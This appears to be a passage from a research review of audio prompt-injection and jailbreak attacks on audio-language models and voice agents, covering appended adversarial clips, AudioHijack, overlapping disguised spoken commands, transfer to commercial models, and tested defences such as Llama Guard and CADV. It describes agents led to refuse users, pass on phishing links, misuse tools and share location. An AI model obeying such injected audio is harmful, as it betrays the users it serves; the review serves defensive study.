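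This design is closer to normal use than a recording made for a model to process later. However, Liu and colleagues describe their physical results as evidence from particular cases, to be interpreted within the devices and settings they tested. In a room, the user's voice helps mask their injected sound but also competes with it for the model's attention. Neither effect applies to an appended clip, which plays after the user's speech.

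*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) tested speech recognisers on adversarial speech played through a loudspeaker and recorded on smartphones, with normal speech played and recorded the same way as a control. The word error rate was 7.45% for normal speech and 78.23% for adversarial speech, so playback alone can't explain the failure. The phones faced the loudspeaker in one indoor setting, and the researchers leave other rooms, devices, distances and noise levels to future work.

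| Study | Main target | When the attacker's sound plays | Physical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Song and colleagues | Eight audio-language models | After the question | One room, two layouts, 1 to 3 metres |
| Sadasivan and colleagues | Qwen2-Audio | Alone, or over the user's speech | Noise played through the air |
| Liu and colleagues | Audio-language models that use tools | Over the user's speech | Varied distance, angle and overlap; volunteers with one commercial phone |
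| *Beyond Waveform Robustness* | Speech recognisers | As part of the speech itself | One indoor setting, phones facing the loudspeaker |

Of the four studies, only the one by Chen, Song and colleagues tested sound played after a user's question. The researchers report no control like the one in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, so, as in the digital tests, it is unclear how often the unaltered spoken instruction would have worked alone.

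### The listening study

A third-party attacker also has to consider the user, who hears the clip. Chen, Song and colleagues recruited 30 English speakers through an online survey platform and asked them to choose whether each recording contained no instruction, a harmful instruction, a harmless instruction, or an unclear instruction. There were three recordings of each kind, and silent recordings were included to check whether participants were paying attention.

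| Recording | Judgement | Share of judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken harmful request, unaltered | Harmful instruction | 77% |
| The same kind of request with a perturbation | Harmful instruction | 83% |
| Speeded-up request with a perturbation | Unclear instruction | 65% |
| Harmless speech with a perturbation | Harmless instruction | 73% |
| Sound effects and music with a perturbation | No instruction | 90% |

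Listeners rarely heard a command in the altered sound effects and music. Most could not understand the sped-up requests, but most could still tell that someone was giving an instruction, which might make a user suspicious. In nearly a quarter of judgements, listeners did not classify even the unaltered harmful requests as harmful, so small differences between the other figures mean little.

The study's participants heard the clips under different conditions from a victim of the attack. They filled in a questionnaire instead of talking to an assistant, and the researchers mention no spoken question before the clips, either live or recorded. Someone who has just asked a question expects an answer, and may find unexplained birdsong stranger than a survey participant would.

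The recordings also came from the user-attacker tests. The researchers compared their clips with clips from three earlier user-attacker methods, and the unaltered recordings were harmful requests. The researchers do not mention including clips that make an assistant refuse a victim's question. Such clips made from music or sound effects might sound similar to the ones tested, because both types of attack allowed a perturbation of almost any size, but the study did not measure this.

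The answer options also did not separate ordinary sounds from unnatural ones. A participant who heard a harsh noise with no words in it would correctly choose "no instruction", the same answer as for ordinary rain. The 90% figure therefore shows that people did not recognise a command, but it does not show whether they thought the clip was a normal sound. Chen, Song and colleagues acknowledge that the perturbations may sound unnatural, and suggest making them inaudible in future by keeping them quiet enough for the carrier to mask them.

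The study had few listeners and only three recordings, which can't represent the range of possible sound effects. The researchers excluded anyone who failed an attention check, but it is unclear whether the 30 participants include those people. The platform does not let researchers collect demographic information, for privacy reasons, so any differences in the listeners' age or hearing are unknown.

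### Toxicity scores for transcripts

Chen, Song and colleagues also measured concealment automatically. They transcribed the clips with Whisper and gave the transcripts to OpenAI's moderation service, which scores text from 0 to 1 by how toxic it appears. Clips with openly spoken instructions scored above 0.7 when the attacker was the user and above 0.3 when the attacker was a third party. Clips that used harmless speech, sound effects or music as the carrier scored close to 0. Speeding up instructions to three times normal speed, rather than twice, reduced the score from 0.35 to 0.02, and the attack still succeeded in every trial.

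The researchers conclude that the attack can work without the victim noticing, but a transcript score is a poor measure of what a victim notices. A recogniser finds few or no words in music, so music scores low however strange it sounds. The score also depends on the attacker's wording. The third-party instruction contains a swear word, which probably accounts for much of its score. A polite instruction to refuse could score almost 0 and still be clearly audible to everyone in the room.

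The scores are more useful for judging software that checks transcripts. They suggest that such software would miss clips without recognisable speech, although a filter that examines the model's reply might still catch some.

### AudioHijack's perceptual measures

A recording altered by AudioHijack has to sound like the original, whereas an appended clip only has to sound harmless. Chen, Wang and colleagues compared their method, which shapes the perturbation like natural reverberation, with two standard methods that add it directly. One limits the largest change at any point of the wave, and the other penalises the total energy of the change.

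The table gives their results for speech carriers. PESQ estimates how good speech would sound to a listener, on a scale from about 1 to 4.5, and STOI estimates how intelligible it is, from 0 to 1. The energy column gives the difference from the reference recording as a share of the finished sound's energy, converted from their decibel figures.

| Method | Energy of the difference | PESQ | STOI |
|---|---|---|---|
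| Direct, with a limit on the largest change | about 1/10 | 1.18 | 0.77 |
| Direct, with a penalty on total energy | about 1/160 | 2.23 | 0.90 |
| AudioHijack | about 1/850 | 3.16 | 0.92 |

AudioHijack produced much better estimated sound quality than either standard method. Speech was only slightly more intelligible with AudioHijack than with the energy penalty, so listeners could probably follow the words either way, but the energy penalty would leave more audible noise.

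Measured distortion depends on the reference recording. For AudioHijack, Chen, Wang and colleagues compared the adversarial audio with a version of the original to which they had already added reverberation, so the reverberation doesn't count as distortion. This is reasonable if the user has never heard the original, as with a recording of a meeting they missed, but someone who knows a song well might notice that it now seems to come from a different room.

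The researchers did not test with human listeners, so their claim that users would not notice the changes rests on these measures and on comparisons of spectra. They rejected the masking technique that Chen, Song and colleagues propose for future work, citing earlier research in which simple filtering removed such perturbations. Chen, Wang and colleagues did not play the altered recordings through loudspeakers, and they leave tests on real devices to future work. A room would add its own reverberation to the artificial reverberation that carries the attack, which could weaken the perturbation even if the recording still sounded natural.

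## Tests on unseen models and commercial voice agents

In most of the tests described so far, the researchers had the weights of the model they attacked. Companies such as OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their main voice models private, so an outsider can't calculate how a change in the sound would change the answer. An attacker can still optimise a clip on an open model, known as a surrogate, and then play it to the closed one. A clip's success on a model it wasn't optimised on is called transfer.

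### What can carry over to another model

The attacker optimises the adversarial clip to lower the loss on a surrogate model. The clip lowers the loss on another model only if both models respond to the same details of the sound, for example because they share an audio encoder. The attacker gets no feedback from the target model during optimisation and can find out whether the clip works only by playing it to the target.

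Spoken instructions transfer to unseen models much more easily than perturbations do, because any model that understands speech may follow them regardless of any added perturbation. The success of a clip containing an instruction on an unseen model therefore counts as evidence of a transferred perturbation only if the same instruction usually fails without the perturbation.

Transfer also matters for open models that use discrete audio tokens, because Chen, Song and colleagues had no other way to attack them.

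### Transfer between open models

Chen, Song and colleagues optimised recordings on each of eight open models and played them to the other seven and to two discrete models, SpeechGPT and ICHIGO. They tested only attacks by the user, with a perturbation laid over each spoken harmful request. The results therefore don't show how often an appended clip would transfer between these models.

The table compares recordings optimised on the target itself with recordings optimised on other models. The averages are calculated from the published figures.

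| Target | Own recordings, per trial | Transferred, per trial (range) | Transferred, per trial (average) | Transferred, per prompt (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLSP | 69.2% | 23.1–53.9% | 37.4% | 37.4% |
| ICHIGO | not tested | 14.8–37.0% | 24.1% | 24.1% |
| LLaMA-Omni | 53.6% | 10.7–28.6% | 20.4% | 20.4% |
| SALMONN | 100.0% | 10.0–36.7% | 19.4% | 66.7% |
| Mini-Omni | 40.3% | 11.0–20.3% | 14.7% | 47.9% |
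| Qwen-Audio | 82.5% | 2.5–22.5% | 12.3% | 33.9% |
| Mini-Omni2 | 48.7% | 2.2–22.6% | 8.3% | 23.1% |
| SpeechGPT | not tested | 1.4–5.0% | 2.5% | 12.0% |
| LLaSM | 85.8% | 0.3–3.3% | 2.0% | 10.3% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 83.6% | 0.0–1.8% | 0.5% | 1.7% |

Transferred recordings succeeded much less often on every model for which a comparison is possible. The success rate fell most on Qwen2-Audio, from 83.6% to about 0.5%. The researchers suggest that Qwen2-Audio resists transfer because its developers trained it on private data.

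The differences in transfer may also reflect how readily each model answers harmful requests without an attack. The researchers left out requests that a model had already answered harmfully, and the percentages indicate how many remained. Qwen2-Audio's percentages fit all 50 requests, most of SpeechGPT's fit 44, and LLaSM's fit 39. These three models gave few harmful answers to plain spoken requests and were also the hardest to attack by transfer. BLSP's percentages fit only 13 requests, so it had answered the other 37 harmfully without any attack.

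Transfer may therefore succeed mostly on models with weak safety training, where a small disturbance is enough to turn a refusal into an answer. Mini-Omni doesn't fit this pattern well, since its figures imply 40 remaining requests and a fairly high transfer rate. The researchers don't report playing the same requests with random noise of equal strength, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the optimised perturbation.

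The small sets also make some rates unreliable. SALMONN's results are consistent with a set of only three requests, so its 66.7% would mean two out of three.

Adversarial audio may transfer better between closely related models. Recordings made on Mini-Omni worked better on Mini-Omni2 than those from any other surrogate, and the same was true in reverse. But recordings made on Qwen-Audio never worked on its successor, Qwen2-Audio, so an older model from the same developer isn't always a good surrogate.

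### GPT-4o-Audio

Chen, Song and colleagues tested one closed model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio. Users attacking it with transferred recordings never got it to produce prohibited content. Appended clips, which had to make the model give a fixed refusal chosen by the attacker, succeeded on 13% to 34% of prompts, depending on which of the eight open models served as the surrogate.

These are per-prompt rates. If P is the per-prompt rate, all prompts are equally easy to attack and attempts are independent, the chance p that a single attempt succeeds is

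p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/10)

For P = 13%, this gives 1 − 0.87^0.1, or about 1.4%, and for P = 34%, 1 − 0.66^0.1, or about 4.1%. A third-party attacker with one chance per question would then succeed on roughly one question in 70 with the worst surrogate and one in 25 with the best.

The per-trial rate must lie between one tenth of the per-prompt rate, if each successful prompt worked only once in ten attempts, and the full per-prompt rate, if each worked every time.

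| Per-prompt rate | Lowest possible per-trial rate | Equal prompts, independent attempts | Highest possible per-trial rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 1.3% | 1.4% | 13% |
| 34% | 3.4% | 4.1% | 34% |

The estimate of 1% to 4% is close to the lower limit, and the true rate is probably higher because successes tend to cluster on easier prompts. In transfer tests on open models whose answers varied between attempts, the average per-trial rate was about two to three times what the formula predicts. If GPT-4o-Audio behaved similarly, its per-trial rate would be between 3% and 12%, but this is a guess based on other models and another kind of attack.

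It is also unclear whether the perturbation caused these successes. The clips were of the "Base" kind, and apart from the example about stars, the researchers don't report how GPT-4o-Audio responded to the spoken instruction alone.

Chance could explain most of the differences in success rate between surrogates, even though the spoken instruction was the same each time and only the perturbation changed. If the test used 50 questions and all eight sets of clips had the same true success rate, the highest and lowest measured rates would typically differ by up to about 17 percentage points. The observed difference was 21 points.

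The contrast with the user-attacker's 0% is weak evidence that audio placed after a prompt is more dangerous. The researchers attribute that 0% to safety training and to filters that check the model's input and output for harmful requests and answers. A rude refusal to answer a harmless question gives such a filter little to detect. The researchers tried targets such as hateful remarks and false medical claims only on Qwen-Audio, so there is no evidence that an appended clip made GPT-4o-Audio produce such output.

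OpenAI has since released GPT-Live, a full-duplex system. Two research groups later tested commercial systems, with results given below, but neither lists GPT-Live among its targets. The figures for GPT-4o-Audio can't be applied to GPT-Live, because GPT-Live handles the end of a user's turn differently.

### AudioHijack on thirteen open models

Chen, Wang and colleagues tested AudioHijack, which alters recordings that users give to an assistant, on 13 open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Nine used continuous audio representations, three used discrete tokens and one, Kimi-Audio, used both.

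The researchers tried to induce six kinds of misbehaviour: claiming to be unable to hear the audio, refusing an ordinary request, stating a falsehood, passing on a phishing link, adopting a persona such as a pirate's, and misusing a tool. For each target reply, they chose one 15-second recording at random, optimised it with 100 user instructions and tested it with 100 others. Ten target replies, 13 models and 100 instructions gave 13,000 trials for the five kinds that don't involve tools. Three commercial language models judged whether each reply showed the intended behaviour, and the researchers averaged their verdicts.

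The average success rate with unseen instructions ranged from 79% to 96%. Both ends of this range come from the tool tests, which covered only Ultravox-v5, Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral-Mini, the three models that can use tools. The 79% average was for the calendar-and-email target, where the success rate was 59% on Voxtral-Mini and 95% and 83% on the other two models. For the five other kinds of misbehaviour, the averages across all 13 models were between 84% and 94%.

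These rates are high partly because the researchers optimised each recording on the same model they tested. They show what an attacker with access to the model's weights can do, and that the user's choice of instruction offers little protection, but they do not measure whether the recordings work on other models.

### Agents from Microsoft and Mistral

Chen, Wang and colleagues also attacked three models that companies host for developers: Phi-4-Multimodal-instruct on Microsoft Azure, and Mistral AI's Voxtral-Mini-latest and Voxtral-Small-latest. They optimised recordings on local copies of Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral-Mini, then sent 50 successful trials for each kind of misbehaviour to the hosted models.

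| Misbehaviour | Phi-4-Multimodal on Azure | Voxtral-Mini-latest | Voxtral-Small-latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims it can't hear the audio | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuses the request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| States a falsehood | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Passes on a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Adopts a persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuses a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |
| Average of the six | 75% | 72% | 45% |

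In the first two columns, the attackers had a local version of the hosted model or of a very close relative, so these results do not test transfer to an unknown model in the usual sense. The attackers did not know the exact format in which the hosted service describes tools to the model, and they kept their own tool definitions and local randomness settings. The results show that knowing the weights is largely enough for the attack to work, even when someone else runs the model with an unfamiliar tool format.

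Voxtral-Small is a better test of transfer because its language model is different from Voxtral-Mini's and much larger, with 24 billion parameters instead of 3 billion. Success fell to an average of 45%, and only 14% of attempts produced a phishing link. The researchers explain that an exact link is difficult to induce on a different model, which is plausible, since one wrong character makes a link useless. The two models have the same audio encoder, which probably helped the recordings that did work. The test therefore provides little evidence about a commercial model with an encoder the attacker has never seen, and the researchers say that transfer between model families remains weak.

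The percentages in the table cover only trials that had already succeeded locally. Selecting recordings this way is realistic, because an attacker can test them at home and discard the failures. But each trial also includes the user's instruction, which the attacker can't choose. The average local success rate for tool misuse was about 85% on Phi-4-Multimodal and 86% on Voxtral-Mini. If the trials that failed locally would also have failed on the hosted service, the overall rates for tool misuse would be roughly 50% and 56%, rather than the 58% and 65% in the table. Each percentage in the table is based on 50 trials, so one near 50% could be off by about 14 points by chance.

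The outcomes included web searches the user hadn't asked for, downloads from an address the attacker chose, and emails containing the user's information. The researchers used placeholder addresses and isolated test environments, so no real person lost data. They supplied the tools themselves and describe their targets as simple voice agents. They did not test phones, smart speakers or complete assistants. A finished product might ask the user to confirm before sending an email, or might not let the model send one at all.

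### What the vendors said

Chen, Wang and colleagues reported the problem to Microsoft and Mistral and gave them working examples. They do not say whether either company changed its service afterwards. They have since published their code and data.

IEEE Spectrum asked Mistral and Microsoft for comment. Mistral did not reply, according to Futurism's *The Quiet Place*. Microsoft acknowledged the findings in a statement and said such research helps people understand the subject better, as summarized in CyberInsider's *AI assistants can be hijacked and manipulated by inaudible sounds*. Futurism took the statement as a reason to think twice before connecting important information to Microsoft's voice models.

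Futurism also points out that the attack required the target's full weights, which is its main limit. This protects fewer services than it might seem to, because many commercial systems are built on open models. If a company publishes a model and also sells access to it, attackers can prepare on their own copy without sending the company any suspicious requests.

Chen, Song and colleagues told Meta that its safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, had missed their appended clips. Liu and colleagues, who attacked voice agents with instructions spoken over the user, reported their findings to the teams behind Doubao and Qwen, but don't claim that either team confirmed or fixed anything.

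### Instructions that overlap the user's speech

In July 2026, Liu and colleagues described an attack that doesn't require access to the model's weights, because it uses disguised spoken instructions that play while the user is talking. The instructions start with a phrase resembling a notice that the task has changed, which encourages the model to treat what follows as a new instruction. The attacker also adjusts the loudness and speed of the instructions so that they can compete with the user's voice.

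The researchers generated 2,160 attack recordings using ten kinds of disguise, for tasks ranging from controlling a smart home to managing money. They tested 11 models as agents in a sandbox with more than 50 simulated tools. The sandbox recorded which tools each model tried to use, and another language model, Qwen-Max, helped judge whether the agent had followed the attacker or the user. The published rates are consistent with 200 recordings for each disguise, or 2,000 in all.

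The attacks succeeded in 49.37% of cases on average. Gemini-3-pro-preview, from Google, was the most vulnerable at 69.10%, and gpt-4o-audio-preview, from OpenAI, was close to the average at 49.60%. The lowest rate was 26.95%, for gemini-2.5-flash-lite. Averages across disguises conceal large differences, as this selection shows:

| Disguise | Average of 11 models | gemini-3-pro-preview | gpt-4o-audio-preview |
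|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasonic carrier | 81.6% | 92.0% | 82.0% |
| Pulsed sound | 75.5% | 91.0% | 77.0% |
| Foreign language | 72.4% | 90.5% | 82.5% |
| Dialect | 56.2% | 70.5% | 53.0% |
| Speeded-up speech | 42.3% | 78.5% | 37.0% |
| Whisper | 5.8% | 16.0% | 4.5% |
| All ten disguises | 49.4% | 69.1% | 49.6% |

An attacker would choose a disguise that works, so the average may understate the danger to a particular model. The translated instructions are perhaps the most worrying. They are ordinary speech with no computed perturbation, which a bystander can hear but may not understand, and they succeeded on GPT-4o-Audio more than 80% of the time.

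Models that followed users' instructions better tended to be easier to attack. Without an attack, gemini-3-pro-preview carried out 93% of users' instructions correctly, compared with 42% for gemini-2.5-flash-lite. The researchers conclude that a low attack success rate can reflect a weak model that follows all instructions poorly. Across the 11 models, the correlation between accuracy on ordinary instructions and attack success rate is about 0.8, although with so few models a couple of extreme cases strongly affect it. Qwen3-omni-flash is an exception, with the highest accuracy on ordinary instructions (93.5%) and a below-average attack success rate (45.1%).

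The attacks also cut the average share of users' instructions that agents completed, from 76% to 25%. When the injected speech covered more than three-quarters of the user's speech, completion often fell below 20%. The attacks' success rate stayed level or rose slightly as the overlap increased.

An overlapping instruction has to compete with the user's voice, unlike an appended clip, but the attacker doesn't need to detect when the user has finished speaking. Liu and colleagues did not test instructions placed entirely after the user's speech, so their rates can't be used to estimate the rates for appended clips.

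The results on GPT-4o-Audio suggest that an attacker without access to a model's weights may gain more from a well-disguised spoken command than from an appended perturbation that transfers poorly. Each recording in the sandbox test counts as one attempt, so its 49.6% success rate is comparable to a per-trial rate, which was probably a few per cent for the transferred appended clips. Part of the gap must come from the goals, because voice agents normally receive commands such as "share my location", while a fixed rude refusal is an unusual request. The tests also differed in the position of the sound, the model version and the judging method.

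Liu and colleagues caution that a tool call in their sandbox doesn't prove that a real product would carry out the same action. Their small physical tests provide some evidence. With the attack source half a metre away, average success fell from 69% when it faced the device to 28% when it stood at a right angle. In tests on three unnamed models at 2 to 5 metres, foreign-language instructions worked in 10 of 12 combinations of distance and model.

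Twenty volunteers from the researchers' own laboratory tested the Doubao AI Smartphone, whose voice assistant can operate other apps. Each asked for the weather and a travel route while an injected command played. With the inaudible disguises, the phone carried out the attacker's command in about 60% of trials, and few volunteers noticed anything. In one staged case, the assistant started sharing the phone's live location and texted the link to the attacker. This is stronger evidence than any sandbox result that a commercial assistant can take a harmful action on a third party's instruction, though the test covered only one phone and the attack required special equipment near the victim.

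### Attacks outside research

Researchers staged every attack in the studies and news reports above. None of these sources documents anyone using adversarial audio against real users of an audio-language model.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards. One entry, *Researchers Demonstrate Inaudible Audio Attacks That Hijack AI Voice Assistants* (2026), covers a research demonstration, not an attack on the public. Its AI-generated summary describes inaudible signals that can take over voice assistants and smart speakers. The entry's details suggest that it refers to AudioHijack. If so, the summary needs two corrections, because AudioHijack alters sound that people can hear, and Chen, Wang and colleagues did not test smart speakers.

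The lack of a documented attack is weak evidence that nobody has tried one. A person whose assistant suddenly refuses a harmless question would probably assume it had malfunctioned, and a company that keeps only transcripts may have no record of an adversarial clip that contains no words. Unwanted purchases or messages would be easier to notice, but the victim would still need a recording to show that a sound had caused them.

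## Defences tested against appended and injected clips

Only Chen, Song and colleagues tested defences on appended clips. The AudioHijack study tested defences against altered recordings, and Liu and colleagues tested defences against spoken commands that overlap the user's voice. The results of these last two studies are indirect evidence about appended clips.

In most of these tests, the attacker prepared the audio without taking the defence into account. A defence that fails under those conditions offers little protection, and one that succeeds may still fail against an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence.

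### Reminders and worked examples

A developer can add protective text to the system's instructions without retraining the model. Chen, Song and colleagues knew of no defence designed for audio jailbreaks, so they borrowed two from text models. Self-Reminder surrounds the user's request with reminders to respond responsibly. In-Context Defense adds examples of an assistant refusing harmful questions. The researchers tested both on Qwen2-Audio because its prompt format suited them best.

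The table shows per-trial success rates for appended clips, which had to make the model give the attacker's fixed, rude refusal.

| Carrier | No defence | Reminder | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken instruction | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Speeded-up instruction | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Harmless speech | 100% | 24.4% | 8.6% |
| Sound effect | 100% | 49.7% | 28.7% |
| Music | 100% | 39.1% | 22.9% |

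Neither defence had any effect on clips that speak the attacker's instruction. The researchers explain that the instruction contains only one sensitive word, so Qwen2-Audio doesn't treat it as irresponsible. The worked examples come from a collection of harmful requests and don't teach the model to refuse an instruction to be rude. The researchers say the defences worked better against the other carriers because those contain no such instruction.

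This explains why the spoken instructions kept working, but not why the added text weakened clips made from birdsong or music. One possible reason is that the text changed the model's input. If t is the system's text, the optimisation raises the probability

p( yₜ | t, question, clip )

where yₜ is the attacker's target phrase. With a reminder, the system's text becomes t′, and the attack depends on p( yₜ | t′, question, clip ), which the attacker never optimised. A clip that relies entirely on its perturbation could fail after any change of this kind, whatever the new text means, just as clips optimised for one question failed after others.

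Researchers could check this by replacing the reminder with irrelevant text of the same length. If attack success fell just as far, the reminder's meaning would not be protecting the model, and an attacker could probably restore much of the success rate by including the reminder during optimisation. Chen, Song and colleagues report neither the replacement test nor an attack optimised with the reminder included.

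The per-prompt rates are only slightly higher than the per-trial rates. With the reminder, for example, harmless-speech clips succeeded on 26.0% of prompts and 24.4% of attempts. A clip that still worked on a question therefore worked almost every time, while most of the others never worked. Comparisons between carriers are less certain because the percentages are consistent with 50 questions for harmless speech but only 30 for sound effects and 35 for music. The researchers don't explain the different question counts, and with sets this small, the gap between sound effects and music could be due to chance.

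The way the researchers counted successes may also make the defences look better than they are for the user. If the model responded to the clip with a polite refusal instead of the attacker's exact phrase, the researchers counted this as a failed attack, although the user still got no answer. Worked examples full of refusals might make such replies more likely. The researchers didn't count how many users got a correct answer with the defence in place, and they don't report how the added text affected ordinary questions with no clip.

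When the attacker was the user, both defences reduced attack success with every carrier, including spoken requests. Per-trial success rates ranged from 67.5% to 94.4% without a defence and from 37.5% to 63.2% with one. The spoken requests in these tests were openly harmful, so the reminder and the examples were relevant to them.

### A filter for unsafe content

Meta's classifier Llama Guard 3 labels a request and the model's reply as safe or unsafe. When users attacked the model themselves, Llama Guard 3 flagged between 94.3% and 100% of successful attacks, depending on the carrier. It also flagged between 50% and 100% of failed attacks, including replies that repeated the request but gave no harmful information. Failed attacks made up 5% to 20% of the cases, so the false-alarm rates are based on few examples.

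For appended clips, Llama Guard 3 flagged no cases with any of the five carriers. Chen, Song and colleagues suggest that a single swear word was too subtle a cue, and conclude that the classifier is inadequate against this kind of attacker.

That conclusion assumes that the reply was unsafe, but a refusal breaks no content policy, and the researchers don't name a category of unsafe content that it fits. The user has lost the service, but someone can tell only by comparing the reply with the question. A filter that flagged every swear word would catch these attacks, but it would also flag a lot of ordinary conversation. The 0% figure therefore shows that a filter built to catch unsafe content does not prevent denial of service.

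A better test would use replies that such a filter should catch. The same researchers had used appended clips to make Qwen-Audio encourage self-harm and violence, but they report no Llama Guard results for those replies. The test on refusals also could not measure false alarms, because every clip had worked.

### Compression and added noise

MP3 and AAC compression discard details that people are unlikely to hear, which can remove a quiet perturbation while leaving speech intelligible. Audio Turbulence adds random noise, which can drown out a perturbation.

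Chen, Song and colleagues found that appended clips still succeeded more than 90% of the time after any of these treatments, whether measured per trial or per prompt. Attacks by users became less effective, especially with added noise, but still succeeded on more than 20% of prompts.

The researchers offer two reasons why the appended clips resisted the defences. First, these models accept so many possible inputs and produce so many possible outputs that even a weakened perturbation can affect the reply. Second, safety training has neglected this kind of attack, since some carriers worked with no perturbation. The second reason can apply to a spoken instruction but not to birdsong, which would not make a model recite the attacker's phrase unless it was altered.

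The size of the perturbation, which only the file format limits, probably matters too. If σ_δ is the typical size of the perturbation and σ_n that of the added noise, the perturbation is louder than the noise by

20 log₁₀( σ_δ / σ_n ) decibels

Suppose the noise has a typical size of 0.01 on a scale where the maximum is 1. A perturbation of the same size would be no louder than the noise, but one with a typical size of 0.3 would be about 30 decibels louder, so the noise would hardly change it. Compression also tends to preserve the loudest parts of a sound, which may include the perturbation in a clip like this.

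Appended clips survived the defences better than the users' own attacks, more likely because their target was easier than because their perturbations were larger. A slightly damaged clip may still produce a fixed phrase, and the users' perturbations were also practically unlimited in size when the researchers made a separate one for each request.

Loudness doesn't protect a clip from every change, since appended clips optimised without echoes failed in a real room. Compression and mild noise probably distort the waveform less than echoes do. By default, the researchers optimised clips with simulated echoes, which may also have made the clips more resistant to compression. They could have separated the effects of loudness and simulated echoes by repeating the test with several maximum perturbation sizes, with and without echoes in the optimisation.

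### Defences tested on AudioHijack

Chen, Wang and colleagues knew of no defence designed for AudioHijack, so they adapted several existing methods and developed a detector of their own.

The first defence tested was a prompt that warns the model about hidden instructions in audio and gives one normal and one hijacked example. On Voxtral-Mini, with recordings optimised for the undefended model, the prompt lowered the attack success rate by less than 7 percentage points for most kinds of misbehaviour, and by more for refusals and phishing links.

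This result supports the idea that reminders weakened the appended clips mainly by changing the input, since the AudioHijack recordings already had to work with varied surrounding text. The wording of the prompt may also have contributed, because its second example shows a hijacked reply but not what the assistant should have said.

The next method, self-reflection, asks the model to compare its reply with the user's instruction and say whether the reply reflects an injected command. Because it looks for a mismatch, it is better suited to catching unwanted refusals than a filter for unsafe content. However, it detected only 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of normal replies. It did better when a reply's malicious purpose was obvious, but it almost never caught attacks that made the model refuse or claim it couldn't hear the audio. The researchers explain that such replies look like ordinary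 answers from an assistant that can't help.

This check would be harder to apply to an appended clip. In the AudioHijack tests, the user's instruction was separate from the altered recording, so the researchers could give the instruction to the model for comparison. In a spoken conversation, the question and the clip arrive in one recording, so a system would first have to work out which part came from the user.

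Two further detectors rely on the idea that adversarial audio is fragile. The first hides some of the audio tokens and measures how much the model's predictions change. If P is the model's distribution over possible next tokens with the full audio and P_m the distribution after masking, the score is

D = KL( P ‖ P_m ) + KL( P_m ‖ P )

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Chen, Wang and colleagues tested how well this score separated normal recordings from adversarial ones. The area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, was between 0.71 and 0.85 depending on how many tokens they hid, and hiding fewer worked better. When they set the threshold so that the rates of false alarms and missed attacks were equal, both were between 21% and 36%, which they consider too high for security-critical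 systems.

The second, WaveGuard, distorts the sound itself, for example by filtering it or reducing its sampling rate, and compares the model's behaviour before and after. It was designed for speech recognisers and counts how many characters of the transcript change. An audio-language model can phrase a correct answer in many ways, so Chen, Wang and colleagues compared the predictions. The AUC was below 0.6 for all four distortions. The researchers suggest that the distortions don't remove a perturbation shaped like reverberation, and that the predictions are too unstable to be a good signal. WaveGuard might have done better with its original measure on a task that has one correct output, such as transcription.

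Their own detector looks inside the model for the shift in attention from the user's instruction to the altered audio. It calculates

D_attn = W_data − W_ctx

W_data holds the attention from the reply's tokens to the audio, with a separate value for each attention head in each layer, and W_ctx holds the same values for the user's instruction. The researchers compressed the differences between the two into a few dimensions and trained a simple classifier to separate normal from adversarial cases. It caught 93% of all attacks (recall), and 98% of the cases it flagged were attacks (precision).

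The detector did worse against an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows about the detector and steers the model's attention less strongly. Its precision fell to 90% and its recall to 69%, so the share of attacks it missed rose from 7% to 31%. The weaker steering lowered the attack's success rate by no more than 10 percentage points.

Chen, Wang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between effectiveness and concealment, and their results support that for this change. But the attacker only weakened one term in the objective. A more determined attacker could add a term that directly penalises audio the detector would flag. The 69% is therefore better evidence of how the detector handles a mild adaptation than the strongest one.

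Applying the detector to appended clips would require further work, because its calculation depends on identifying which tokens belong to the audio data and which to the user's instruction. If both are sound in the same recording, someone must first find the boundary between them. Running the detector also requires access to the model's attention values, so a developer who uses a closed model through an online service would have to rely on the provider to run it.

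### Separating voices and checking who is speaking

Liu and colleagues designed a defence against overlapping commands called Cascaded Audio Decoupling and Verification (CADV). It processes the sound before the agent receives it, in these steps:

1. A separation model splits the recording into a main voice and a second track. If the second track is too quiet compared with the main voice, CADV ignores it.
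2. Another model converts each track into a list of numbers that represents the speaker's voice. CADV measures how similar the two lists are, and treats the tracks as different speakers if the similarity falls below a threshold that depends on the second track's loudness.
3. A speech recogniser transcribes the second track. CADV checks that the transcript is long enough to be a command and is not just laughter or an interjection.

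CADV blocks the input only if the second track passes all of these tests. It doesn't need a stored sample of the user's voice, so it suits devices that many people share. The table shows the average attack success rate on 11 models for some of the ten disguises. The last row is the average of the published figures for all ten.

| Disguise | Without CADV | With CADV |
|---|---|---|
| High-frequency sound | 70.6% | 2.3% |
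| Ultrasonic carrier | 81.6% | 34.0% |
| Pulsed sound | 75.5% | 25.1% |
| Foreign language | 72.4% | 29.0% |
| Dialect | 56.2% | 18.8% |
| Speeded-up speech | 42.3% | 20.4% |
| All ten disguises | 49.4% | 13.9% |

CADV reduced the average attack success rate by almost three-quarters, but an attacker who chose the ultrasonic carrier could still succeed 34% of the time. This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' statement that CADV detects ultrasonic attacks especially well, because it can't have stopped more than 66% of them. The detection and success rates may come from different settings, but the researchers don't explain the difference.

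Liu and colleagues also used Qwen3-omni-flash to compare CADV with two defences that only add text to the prompt. The added text reduced attack success somewhat, and CADV reduced it further. They attribute the difference to the text taking effect only after the model has received the mixed sound.

To measure false alarms, the researchers added recorded background noise from six settings to normal instructions, 200 per setting. CADV wrongly blocked none at a public station, one in street traffic, two on a bus and three in a park. It blocked 28 (14%) in a cafeteria and 70 (35%) in a meeting room where several people were talking. Without a stored sample of the user's voice, CADV can't easily distinguish a colleague's conversation from an attacker's command. The researchers suggest asking the user to confirm in such cases, but acknowledge that this is also a burden.

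The attacks in this study always used a voice other than the user's. An attacker who replays a recording of the user's voice or clones it might pass the speaker check. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and leave such attacks to future work, along with versions of CADV that balance detection against delay and energy use on a device.

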